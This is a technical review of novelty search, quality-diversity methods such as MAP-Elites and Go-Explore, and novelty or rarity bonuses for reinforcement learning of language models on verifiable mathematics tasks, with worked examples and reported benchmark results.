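Doncieux and colleagues explain why an even spread is desirable. When nothing indicates which part of the space will be useful, uniform sampling minimizes the average time needed to find a solution. A deceptive reward leads the search away from the solution, so the search does better without it. If the reward led toward the solution, uniform sampling would waste most of the effort.

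In the hard map, the circle that counts as success has a radius of five units and covers about 79 of the map's 40,000 square units. An algorithm that could sample final positions uniformly from the start would need about 510 tries on average to land in it. Novelty search took 35,109 evaluations in the runs that succeeded, so most of those evaluations must have gone into producing networks that can reach the distant parts of the map at all.

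Selection for novelty also seems to favor networks whose offspring behave in more varied ways. Doncieux and colleagues generated 5,000 mutated offspring from each network and counted how many cells of a grid over the maze those offspring reached. Under novelty search, the offspring came to cover more of the maze, and coverage stayed high long after the population had spread to the outer walls. Their explanation is that robots are never spread perfectly evenly, so networks always gain an advantage by producing offspring that move to less crowded areas.

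### What happens when the walls come down

The same reasoning implies that novelty search should struggle in a large space. If the map were ten times as wide and ten times as high, uniform sampling would hit the goal about once in 51,000 tries. This estimate leaves out the work of reaching distant areas.

Lehman and Stanley tested the extreme case by removing two outer walls from the hard map, which let the robot leave the maze and wander indefinitely. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and objective search in 2 of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. The outer walls had done much to keep the search on relevant behavior, because a robot in the enclosed maze has to learn to get around walls to finish somewhere new. Once outside, it can do so by setting off at a slightly different angle, which teaches it nothing useful about the maze.

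The lack of walls is a more reliable warning sign than the number of features in the descriptor. Lehman and Stanley's search did about as well in the enclosed maze when the descriptor used 400 numbers to describe the robot's whole route. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* examines more generally which changes to a descriptor help.

Lehman and Stanley also credit the fact that NEAT starts with simple networks. Small networks can produce only simple behaviors, so the search tends to exhaust those before it reaches complicated ones. This may matter in larger spaces, but the maze result doesn't depend on it. They report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the result in 2009 with randomly structured starting networks and a different evolutionary algorithm. In those experiments, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while combining it with the distance reward produced robots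 that finished closer to the goal. Novelty search doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one.

### Splitting the objective instead

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley make a much broader claim, that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its gradient becomes. The waypoint experiment already shows that searching with a better objective can work as well as searching without one, at least for someone who knows the route. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) found a way to use the original objective without knowing the route.

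Their reward for each time step is the progress the robot makes toward the goal, so the total over a run reflects how much closer the robot has got. They divide the map into 4, 16 or 64 regions and add up the progress made in each region separately, rather than using only the total. *Lexicase selection* then chooses the parents. For each parent, it puts the regional scores in a new random order, keeps only the robots with the best score in the first region, then keeps the best of those in the second, and continues until one robot is left or the scores run out.

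For example, a map might have two regions, west and east. One robot gains 50 units in the west but gets stuck before reaching the east. Another loses 30 units in the west by taking a detour, then gains 20 in the east. Their totals are 50 and −10, so selection on the total always picks the robot that got stuck. Under lexicase selection, the second robot wins whenever the east comes first, which is half the time. The population keeps both robots without the algorithm measuring how different they are.

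Boldi and colleagues ran each method ten times on a version of the deceptive maze. Every method that split the objective found a robot that reached the goal, but the method with an undivided objective did not. MAP-Elites, a QD algorithm that keeps the best solution found in each region of descriptor space, also reached the goal, but more slowly.

The other deceptive problem was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares exactly once. The score is the number of squares visited before the first illegal move. A tour that misses one square scores 63 but may have little in common with any complete tour. Counting the visited squares separately in each of 16 or 64 parts of the board produced longer tours than MAP-Elites found.

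Splitting the maze reward by time, so that each part of the run had its own score, worked about as well as splitting it by region of the map. The split by time is better evidence that deception can be overcome without anyone deciding what counts as different, because dividing the map into regions arguably gives the algorithm much the same information as a descriptor based on position. Diversity may still be necessary, since lexicase selection works largely by preserving robots that are good at different things. Boldi and colleagues did not run novelty search, so it remains unclear which method works better.

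The approach needs a reward that can be split into parts, such as the results of running a program against twenty separate tests. It doesn't work with a verifier that returns only a single pass or fail for a mathematical answer.

### From final positions to text

A final position in the maze is a pair of numbers between 0 and 200, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{2500}$ different responses of 500 tokens each. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so sampling them uniformly would be useless. Many of the readable ones differ only in wording. If the descriptor registers wording, a policy can keep earning credit by rephrasing the same algebra, much as the robot outside the maze can keep setting off at new angles. Novelty search for language therefore needs a substitute for the maze's walls, such as a descriptor that ignores wording or a rule that gives credit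 for novelty only to correct responses.

NEAT also started with networks that could barely steer, so they had little skill to lose when the maze search ignored the reward. But a language model starts with probabilities that already favor readable text and plausible methods, and training it for novelty alone could destroy that knowledge.

Prior knowledge can also greatly reduce the number of evaluations novelty search needs. In Woolley and Stanley's main experiment, six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms chose which robots to breed, most often using a short novelty search to generate the next set of candidates. They solved the hard maze after an average of 7,481 evaluations, less than a quarter of what novelty search needed on its own. Seeing the whole map probably doesn't fully explain their advantage, because the waypoint reward also relied on knowing the route and took 26,954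 evaluations. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also noticed signs that are hard to write into a reward, such as a robot driving in needless loops.

A language model's existing probabilities could similarly steer the search away from unproductive variations. But they also limit what the search can find, because a *novelty bonus* (extra reward for a rollout that differs from others), like GRPO, can only reinforce rollouts that the policy samples.

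## How MAP-Elites and Go-Explore keep good and different solutions

Novelty search ignores quality, so two robots that finish at the same spot in the maze get the same score, even if one took a direct route and the other bumped along every wall. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) says that a search needs some push toward quality when the space of behaviors has no bounds, as in the maze without its outer walls, or when the descriptor is unrelated to the behavior people want.

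Adding performance to novelty creates a different problem, because a single ranking favors whichever kind of solution scores high most easily. Lehman and Stanley compared this to making bacteria and butterflies compete with bears and badgers on speed. The slow kinds would die out, so fast bacteria would never evolve. In their *novelty search with local competition*, each solution competes on performance only with its 15 nearest neighbors in descriptor space, while a separate score rewards it for being far from them. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out that early in a run, when the search has found few solutions, the nearest neighbors can be very different from one another and still have to compete. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, fixes in advance the regions of descriptor space where solutions compete.

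### Three insertions in a small grid

The user of MAP-Elites chooses a performance measure and a few features to serve as the behavior descriptor, then divides each feature's range into intervals. This produces a grid, and the archive holds at most one solution per cell, the elite. The algorithm fills some cells with random solutions and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random, each with the same chance.
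2. Copy its elite and change the copy at random, sometimes mixing in parts of another elite.
3. Run the offspring and measure both its performance and its descriptor.
4. Put the offspring in the cell that matches its descriptor if that cell is empty or the offspring outperforms the occupant. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose the task is to design fast robots. The descriptor is height and weight, each divided into two intervals, so the grid has four cells. The grid starts with two elites, and the table shows what happens to three offspring. Speeds are in meters per second.

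| | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, heavy | Tall, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 | empty | 0.5 | empty |
| Offspring 1: short, heavy, 0.2 | 1.2 | **0.2** | 0.5 | empty |
| Offspring 2: tall, heavy, 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | **0.7** | empty |
| Offspring 3: short, light, 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | empty |

The first offspring is the slowest robot so far, but it enters because its cell is empty. The second is a modified copy of that slow robot. It is tall, and it replaces the tall, heavy robot that scored 0.5. The third is faster than two of the three elites, but it is slower than the elite in its own cell, so it is discarded. The number of filled cells, or *coverage*, has risen from two to three. The *QD score*, which adds up the performance of all the elites and counts empty cells as zero, has risen from 1.7 to 2.1.

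An algorithm that selected for speed alone would probably have dropped the 0.2 robot at once. Novelty search would have kept it, but would not have favored the 0.7 robot over the 0.5 robot, since both have the same descriptor. In the deceptive maze, with final position as the descriptor, the same rule prevents a robot in the dead end from displacing one that stopped halfway along the real route.

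MAP-Elites changes a design and then checks which cell the result belongs in, so it cannot target a particular cell. Some cells may stay empty because no possible design fits them. MAP-Elites also takes less computation than novelty search because it looks up a single occupant for each new solution, while novelty search has to compare each solution with many others to find its neighbors.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that take eight pixels as input and must detect whether a target pattern appears in both the left and right halves. The grid had 512 × 512 cells, with one axis for how much wiring a network used and the other for how modular it was. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites covered more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, or random sampling. It also found better single networks than the ordinary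 algorithm, even though that algorithm searched only for performance. Mouret and Clune called their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) does list similar results from virtual creatures, soft robots and a routing problem, though a list of successes doesn't show how often the approach fails.

### Stepping stones

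A search for many solutions can find a better best solution, and the usual explanation is that it preserves *stepping stones*. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes these as waypoints that nobody knows in advance and that may not increasingly resemble the final solution. The slow, heavy robot in the example was a stepping stone. A poor solution in one cell can be the ancestor of the best solution in another, and uniform parent selection gives it the same chance of having offspring as the best elite.

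Mouret and Clune looked for stepping stones in the family trees of their pixel-reading networks. Most elites had a parent nearby in the grid, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. But many of the best elites had a parent a medium distance away rather than in an adjacent cell. They also traced four randomly chosen elites back to their earliest ancestors and found that the lineages passed through many regions of the grid.

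An indirect family tree is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that a direct search would have failed. A better test is to run a separate search for each cell and compare the results. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 study by Nguyen and colleagues that did this and found that MAP-Elites produced better solutions in each cell than the separate searches did. The researchers called the effect *goal switching*, because work toward one cell's goal helps with another's.

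### A hundred deceptive mazes

Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, ran a larger test of whether QD algorithms overcome deception. They generated 100 mazes on a 6 × 6 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. An agent that hadn't reached the goal after 72 steps got a reward based on its straight-line distance from the goal, so any dead end could trap the agent. Each method trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 units for the same number of steps in the maze, and they averaged the results over six random seeds.

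Soft actor-critic is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that encourages varied actions. An evolution strategy adds random noise to a network's parameters many times and moves the parameters in the directions that scored well. The quality-diversity (QD) rows and the novelty scores use final position as the descriptor.

| Method | Final output solves the maze (%) | Solved at any point in training (%) |
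|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| Evolution strategy, reward only | 17.7 | 60.0 |
| Evolution strategy, novelty only | 19.7 | 64.2 |
| Evolution strategy, both | 21.9 | 63.5 |
| MAP-Elites | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| Voronoi-Elites | 94.2 | 94.2 |

The novelty-only strategy found a solution in 64.2% of mazes but still had one at the end in only 19.7%. MAP-Elites can't lose a solution this way, because nothing else in the cell can score higher. About two-thirds of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from keeping the solutions found, and saving every successful network would close that part. The rest comes from better exploration. The novelty-only strategy updated just five networks by gradient-like steps, so its result is weak evidence about the original novelty search, which had a population of 250.

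Voronoi-Elites keeps up to 72 solutions without using a grid. Whenever the archive exceeds that limit, the method compares the two solutions with the most similar behavior and removes the worse one. Every 20 generations, Feiden and Garcke also cut the archive to 20 solutions by the same rule. They found that these extinctions helped but could not explain why.

The QD score was a poor guide to which version would solve the most mazes. MAP-Elites had its highest QD score when the descriptor recorded the main direction of travel in each fifth of the run, and its lowest when the descriptor was final position. Both versions solved 86.8% of the mazes. A method for language models could likewise fill its archive well without solving more problems.

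### Go-Explore

MAP-Elites changes a whole controller and runs it again from the start, so in a long task it must repeat hundreds of correct actions to get back to the part worth exploring. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method of the same name that instead stores places to continue from.

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier exploration methods failed for two reasons. In *detachment*, the algorithm loses track of a promising area. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for new rooms may find corridors to the left and right, explore the left one for a long time, and forget how to reach the unexplored end of the right one. In *derailment*, the agent's random actions stop it from getting back to a promising area. If 5% of its actions are random and any one of them would ruin the route, a route of 100 actions succeeds about 0.6% of the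 time.

Go-Explore starts with an archive that contains only the initial state. It selects a stored state, favoring promising ones such as those it has rarely visited, and returns to it. The main version does this by restoring a saved copy of the simulator, so the return is exact. The algorithm then explores from there. In the Atari video games, it took 100 random actions, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action at each step. It adds every new state it reaches to the archive, along with the actions that led there.

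A game has too many states to store individually, so Go-Explore groups them into cells. For Atari, it shrinks each screen image to a few coarse gray pixels and puts images that then look the same in one cell. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old route with the new one. MAP-Elites uses the same replacement rule, but applies it to styles of behavior rather than places in a game.

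Go-Explore's first phase produces action sequences that work only if the game unfolds exactly as before. A second phase therefore trains a policy by imitation, using the best of these sequences instead of human demonstrations. Ecoffet and colleagues made the game slightly random during this phase, so the policy had to cope with small disturbances.

The Go-Explore experiments focused on eleven Atari games that were hard to explore or on which algorithms still trailed people. The trained policies beat the average human score on all eleven. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must collect keys and cross many rooms for occasional points, the mean score was 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for people. On Pitfall, earlier algorithms had scored nothing under the same rules, while Go-Explore scored 6,954, just above the human average of 6,463. When the cell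 descriptor used hand-picked information such as the room number and the keys held, the Montezuma score rose by a factor of about 40 to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

Ecoffet and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for success. They gave a second algorithm the same cells as Go-Explore and a bonus for visiting rare ones, but it did not store states or return to them. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used in its exploration phase, this algorithm had never put the object on the shelf. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the policies it trained succeeded in 99% of trials. Both algorithms used the same descriptor, so the difference came from returning to stored states rather than relying on a novelty bonus.

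Another version of Go-Explore works without saved simulator states. A policy learns to travel to a chosen cell and can also explore from there. On both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, exploring with this policy eventually discovered over four times as many new cells as taking random actions did. This result is encouraging for language models, which would also explore with a policy that has already learned a good deal.

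### Adding gradients, and the cost of storing networks

Random changes work badly on large networks because hardly any of them help. *Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites* (Nilsson and Cully, 2021) reports that users of MAP-Elites typically kept the number of parameters below 100. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (Colas, Madhavan and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to larger networks with evolution strategies, which need a great many trials. Nilsson and Cully's algorithm, PGA-MAP-Elites, instead uses reinforcement learning to produce half of the offspring. These come from gradient steps toward higher reward, with a second network, the *critic*, estimating how much reward each action will lead to. The other half still come from random variation, and the grid and the replacement rule stay the same.

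Those gradients all point toward reward, so in a deceptive task they can point the wrong way. *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues, 2020) introduced QD-PG, which adds gradients for diversity. QD-PG has one critic for the task reward and another for a diversity reward, which is higher when a robot visits states far from those in an archive. It updates each selected network to increase one or the other, chosen at random. In a simple deceptive maze, QD-PG scored −24 (higher is better), while PGA-MAP-Elites scored −126, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

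Pierrot and colleagues also tried adding the task and diversity rewards, which is what a novelty bonus does. In one task, a four-legged robot had to run forward as fast as possible but started in front of a three-walled trap. Alternating between the two rewards scored 1,540. Adding them scored 1,013, no better than diversity alone (1,014) or task reward alone (1,139). They suggest that the two gradients canceled each other out. The test used only one robot and five seeds, and a different weighting might have worked better, so it doesn't rule out novelty bonuses, but it is a reason to compare adding the rewards with alternating between them.

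All these methods store whole networks. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity with Limited Resources*, give typical figures of about 1,000 networks in the archive and 100 new ones on the graphics processor at each iteration. These numbers are manageable for robot controllers, but a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An archive of 1,000 such models would need 14 terabytes, and running each one to measure its behavior would take additional computation.

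The number of cells can also grow too large. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) avoids this by dividing the space into a chosen number of regions, however many features it has.

Some methods reduce the computing resources that the networks need. Wang and colleagues let all solutions share their early layers and store only the last few separately, which cut graphics memory to 16% of the usual amount on robot tasks and 3.7% on Atari. *Generating Behaviorally Diverse Policies with Latent Diffusion Models* (Hegde, Zentner and colleagues, 2023) compresses a finished archive thirteenfold into one model that generates controllers on request, keeping 98% of the reward and 89% of the coverage. *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement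 Learning* (Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues, 2024) trains a single policy that takes the desired descriptor as an input.

Language-model researchers mostly store something smaller, such as the model's solutions (as EliteReplay does) or training problems, or they train a few models to differ and keep no archive. MAP-Elites itself works well on text. According to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from LORIA, the French laboratory where Mouret works, Meta used MAP-Elites to find adversarial prompts for Llama 3, and Google used it in AlphaEvolve, which has made mathematical discoveries.

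### Returning to the middle of a response

Returning to an earlier state is easy for a language model because the state is just the text so far. The software can put the first 300 tokens of a response back into the context and sample a new continuation. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses this to adapt Go-Explore to RLVR. Its method, FR3E, first samples a complete response from the current policy and calculates the entropy at every token. It then cuts the response at the few positions with the highest entropy, where the policy's probabilities were most spread out over possible next tokens. From each cut, it samples several new endings, and the verifier checks them.

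The share of correct endings estimates how promising the text up to that cut is. If two of eight endings from the first cut are correct and six of eight from the second, the values are 0.25 and 0.75, which suggests that the text in between helped. FR3E compares each ending with the average for its own cut, so it gives more specific credit than GRPO, which spreads one score over a whole response. It then multiplies the advantages at cut $j$ by

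$$\alpha_j = e^{-(V_j - V_{j-1})}$$

where $V_j$ is the share of correct endings from that cut. Here the factor is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, so the update is weaker where the response is already going well. If the value had fallen from 0.75 to 0.25, the factor would have been 1.65. Zheng and colleagues intend this to keep the policy from settling too early on a successful path.

They compared FR3E with GRPO plus a higher clipping bound and a filter that removes unanimous groups. FR3E raised average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks from 54.3% to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.5% to 65.6% for the 32B model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already had specialized mathematical training, the average rose from 58.5% to 60.3%, with no change on AIME 2024. Some of the benchmark gains amount to only a few problems, and even the largest, 7.5 points on AMC23, is three problems out of 40.

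The two methods used different amounts of sampling. Zheng and colleagues say that matching the amounts is infeasible because partial responses take less compute than full ones. But a comparison could match the total number of generated tokens. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the gain comes from branching at uncertain tokens. A control that branched at random positions would also help. The benchmark scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the policy kept more strategies.

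FR3E may fail to branch where the most diversity has been lost. Zhou and Li found that RLVR removed alternatives mainly at the opening of a solution. Once a policy almost always opens the same way, its entropy there is low, so FR3E will tend to branch elsewhere. FR3E also drops prompts whose initial rollouts all fail, although Go-Explore helped most on tasks with almost no reward.

FR3E, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, has no archive. Each training step starts from a fresh response, uses the branches for an update, and then discards them. FR3E deals with derailment because the return is exact, but it doesn't deal with detachment because it has no stored copy of a rare approach to return to if the policy stops producing it.

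*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) describes a system that does keep an archive while playing text adventure games. The system stores the states it has reached, uses a language model to pick the most promising one, and replays the recorded commands to return to it. With 1,000 game actions, it performed about as well as reinforcement learning methods that used 100 to 800 times as many. But it puts what it has learned into the model's prompt and never updates the model's parameters.

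## Rewarding correct solutions that are rare

GRPO gives every correct rollout for a prompt the same advantage, so an unusual method gets no extra reward. The simplest way to bring novelty search into RLVR is to adjust the advantage with a novelty bonus and leave the sampling, verifier and update unchanged. The four methods here differ in what the bonus compares, which can be final answers, strategies, whole responses, or how improbable the text is under the starting model. Other methods measure rarity using learned classifiers, hidden states or gradients.

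### Lost diversity spreads to unsolved problems

A problem whose rollouts have all failed gives GRPO no signal. If training on the other problems didn't affect it, the policy would keep answering it just as the base model does. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, checked whether this happens. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 7,500 competition problems and, in separate runs, on 3,840 harder ones. Throughout training, they counted the distinct final answers sampled so far for each problem, and drew the same number of samples from the base model for comparison.

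On problems with no correct answer so far, the policy in training had produced fewer distinct answers than the base model. Those problems had supplied no reward signal, so the loss of diversity must have spread from problems the policy was already solving. Song and colleagues also counted solved problems. The policy in training solved them faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more of the training set with the same number of samples. This suggests that theIoss of diversity was harmful, and that the policy was not just ruling out silly answers.

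### Counting final answers

A policy can word a solution in countless ways, but a mathematics problem has few plausible final answers. Even with many samples, the base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, so Song and colleagues could simply count them. Their first bonus for answer $a$ to problem $x$ is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times training has sampled that answer. A new answer earns 1, one seen four times earns 0.5, and one seen a hundred times earns 0.1. They multiply the bonus by 0.1 or 0.2 and add it to the advantage. They also stop the update from changing the final-answer tokens directly, so the policy can't collect the bonus just by attaching a random number to its usual reasoning.

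This version solved more training problems but did not consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers hurt the test results. The formula comes from problems with noisy payoffs, such as choosing among slot machines, where another try improves the estimate. A verifier's scores have no such noise, so a second visit to a wrong answer provides no new information about it.

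Their improved versions can also penalize. UCB-Con subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns extra credit until training has sampled it four times and loses credit after that. On the easier problems the constant was 1, so a new answer earned nothing and every familiar one lost credit. Another version, Batch, ignores history and penalizes agreement among the $n$ rollouts in a group:

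$$b_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a_j]$$

If five of eight rollouts answer 12, each of the five gets −4/8, while a rollout with an answer of its own gets 0.

The table shows pass@32, in percent, averaged over three random seeds and a set of mathematics benchmarks. "Best" is each run's best checkpoint and "final" is its last.

| Model and training problems | GRPO, best | Batch, best | GRPO, final | Batch, final |
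|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier | 46.5 | 46.7 | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama, harder | 47.4 | 46.9 | 36.2 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, easier | 63.4 | 62.9 | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen, harder | 62.7 | 63.1 | 58.0 | 59.4 |

Batch leads GRPO by 1.4 to 4.8 points at the end of training, but their best checkpoints score about the same. In every row, GRPO's best checkpoint also beats Batch's last. So the penalty mostly slows a late decline that early stopping could avoid, although picking the best checkpoint by test score makes early stopping look easier than it is. The gain in accuracy is more robust, since UCB-Con's best pass@1 was 1.0 to 2.5 points above GRPO's in all four settings.

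These bonuses can't distinguish a proof by induction from a proof by contradiction, because all correct responses to a problem share one final answer. They mainly spread out the policy's guesses on problems it fails to solve. In groups of eight rollouts, Batch produced 5.4 distinct answers on unsolved problems and GRPO produced 4.8, while both produced 2.3 on solved ones.

Song and colleagues also analyze a simplified model in which $K$ possible chains of reasoning lead to only $m$ answers. If trying one chain reveals nothing about the others, counting answers doesn't help in the worst case, and the reward lost while searching can grow with $K$. If trying one chain reveals every other chain with the same answer, the loss over $T$ attempts grows only as $\sqrt{mT\log T}$. A language model presumably falls in between, so the theory supports counting answers only to the extent that learning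 from one solution carries over to others with the same answer.

### Grouping solutions by strategy

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, compare methods instead of answers. Their technique, Uniqueness-Aware RL, gives a judge model all eight rollouts for a problem and asks it to group those that take the same overall approach. The prompt tells the judge to disregard differences in sub-steps. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the policy, such as a 72B Qwen model for a 7B one. The advantage of rollout $i$ becomes

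$$A_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $f_i$ is the number of rollouts in its group and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary GRPO.

Suppose five rollouts solve a quadratic equation correctly with the formula, one solves it correctly by factoring, and two share a third approach that fails. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO gives each correct rollout +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. With $\alpha = 1$, the five rollouts that use the formula get +0.12 each, the one that factors keeps its +0.58, and the two wrong ones get −0.87 each. The rare solution gets five times as much credit as each common one only because the method reduces the credit for common ones.

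We can calculate how much this slows the narrowing for a toy policy with one logit per approach and probabilities that match this group. With a step of size 1, GRPO would raise the logit for the formula by 2.89 and the one for factoring by 0.58. Uniqueness-Aware RL would raise them by 0.94 and 0.65. The common method still gains on the rare one, but much more slowly.

The weight multiplies the advantage, which is zero when every rollout in a group is correct, so such a group still produces no update, however varied its solutions. The weight also applies to wrong rollouts, so an unusual failure gets a larger penalty than a common one. It also shrinks updates on easy problems, where most rollouts are correct and use the same method. Chen and colleagues found that avoiding further training on such problems helps preserve pass@256, so some of the weight's benefit may come from these smaller updates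 rather than from rewarding rare strategies. Shuffling the judge's labels among the correct rollouts would test this, because it would keep the smaller updates but remove the link to strategy.

Hu and colleagues report AUC@K, which is roughly the average of pass@k over every k from 1 to K. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.1% at K = 64 before reinforcement learning, 11.6% after GRPO and 16.0% after Uniqueness-Aware RL. On medical cases, it scored 56.0% after GRPO and 56.4% after Uniqueness-Aware RL. On mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, GRPO lowered AUC@256 from 29.1% to 27.3%, while Uniqueness-Aware RL left it unchanged at 29.1%.

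The margins were smaller against stronger competitors. With Qwen3-8B, Uniqueness-Aware RL reached an AUC@64 of 21.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 20.5% for a method that concentrates training on high-entropy tokens. On physics problems it scored 36.5%, compared with 36.1% for DAPO.

To look at strategies directly, Hu and colleagues also collected several human solutions to each of 20 hard AIME problems, merged those with the same core idea, and checked which ideas appeared among the correct responses in 32 samples. The trained model covered more ideas than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five ideas, while the original model found two. But the comparison was with the model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that the uniqueness weight was responsible. GRPO alone might also have raised coverage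 by making more of the 32 samples correct.

### Remembering earlier solutions

Uniqueness-Aware RL looks at one group of rollouts at a time, so it has no record of what the policy did earlier in training. A separate team, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, adds a memory, which makes their method the closest of the four to a novelty archive. A small model turns each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meaning. ExTra compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The bonus for response $y$ with embedding $z$ is

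$$r_{\text{int}}(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\left(1 - \max_{z' \in \Phi(x)} \cos(z, z')\right)$$

The memory $\Phi(x)$ holds the other rollouts in the group and earlier correct responses to the same prompt. Only the nearest neighbor counts, which makes this close to the novelty score from the maze with $k = 1$. But the memory is much shorter: Lehman and Stanley's search used an archive of the latest 250 entries, while ExTra keeps the six most recent correct responses per prompt. Its groups also contain six rollouts, so a single group can replace all the earlier responses if every rollout is correct.

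ExTra adds the bonus, multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$, after GRPO has normalized the rewards. Suppose all six rollouts are correct, but five resemble one another, with a nearest similarity of 0.9, and the sixth has a nearest similarity of 0.6. GRPO gives all six an advantage of zero. With $\gamma = 1$, ExTra gives the five +0.1 each and the sixth +0.4, which shifts probability toward the sixth. Adding the bonus before normalization would make its size hard to control, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation would turn trivial differences into full-sized advantages.

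The full method also has a procedure for prompts where every rollout fails. It takes the partial response that the policy wrote with the lowest average entropy and samples new endings from there. Hu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Qwen3-1.7B, with these averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| New endings only | 48.0 | 65.2 |
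| Novelty bonus only | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| Both | 52.0 | 73.2 |

The bonus alone added about four points to each measure. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method added 1.0 point to pass@1 and 2.6 to pass@16.

The bonus raised pass@1 as much as pass@16, which is a little surprising because preserving alternatives should mainly help when there are many attempts. This is possibly because the bonus is never negative. In a group where every response is correct, the bonus makes all of them more likely relative to wrong responses, which GRPO does not do. Giving every correct response the same small bonus, whether novel or not, would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

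Too large a bonus can harm the model it trains. With both parts active, $\gamma = 0.5$ gave a pass@16 of 68.2%, but $\gamma = 5$ gave 60.9%, below plain GRPO, and pass@1 also fell to 41.6%. The gains also depend on how difference is measured. With $\gamma = 1$, rewarding unusual embeddings raised pass@1 by four points and pass@16 by eight, while rewarding unusual four-token sequences raised each by only three.

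### Surprising the starting model

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, measure rarity against a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. For each token in a response, they compute the negative logarithm of its probability under that copy. A token with a probability of 90% scores 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6. Their responses ran to about 25,000 tokens, nearly all of them predictable, so an average over the whole text barely differed between responses. They therefore average only the 100 most surprising tokens, which gives a score $s$. The reward for a correct response is then

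$$R = R_{\text{base}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}, -2, 2\right)$$

where $R_{\text{base}}$ is the verifier's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ among the correct responses to that prompt. If three correct responses score 3.0, 3.2 and 4.0, their bonuses are −0.09, −0.05 and +0.14. The more predictable solutions lose some reward and the surprising one gains.

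The frozen copy of the starting model gives the bonus a fixed reference, whereas the current policy would change during training. However, the bonus measures distance from the starting model, not variety. If five of six correct responses used the same method, one that was unlikely under the starting model, those five would still tend to score higher than the sixth. A bonus based on counts or an archive would by then have started to favor the sixth.

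Maniparambil and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B entirely on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics. The model first learned to imitate puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek model, then went through reinforcement learning with or without the bonus. On the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 was 16% for the original model, 23% after imitation, 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 36% with the bonus. Pass@1 was nearly the same without the bonus (2.8%) as with it (3.2%). The bonus raised pass@32 from 75.4% to 76.7% on AIME 2025 but lowered it from 73.0% to 71.0% on the easier OlymMATH set.

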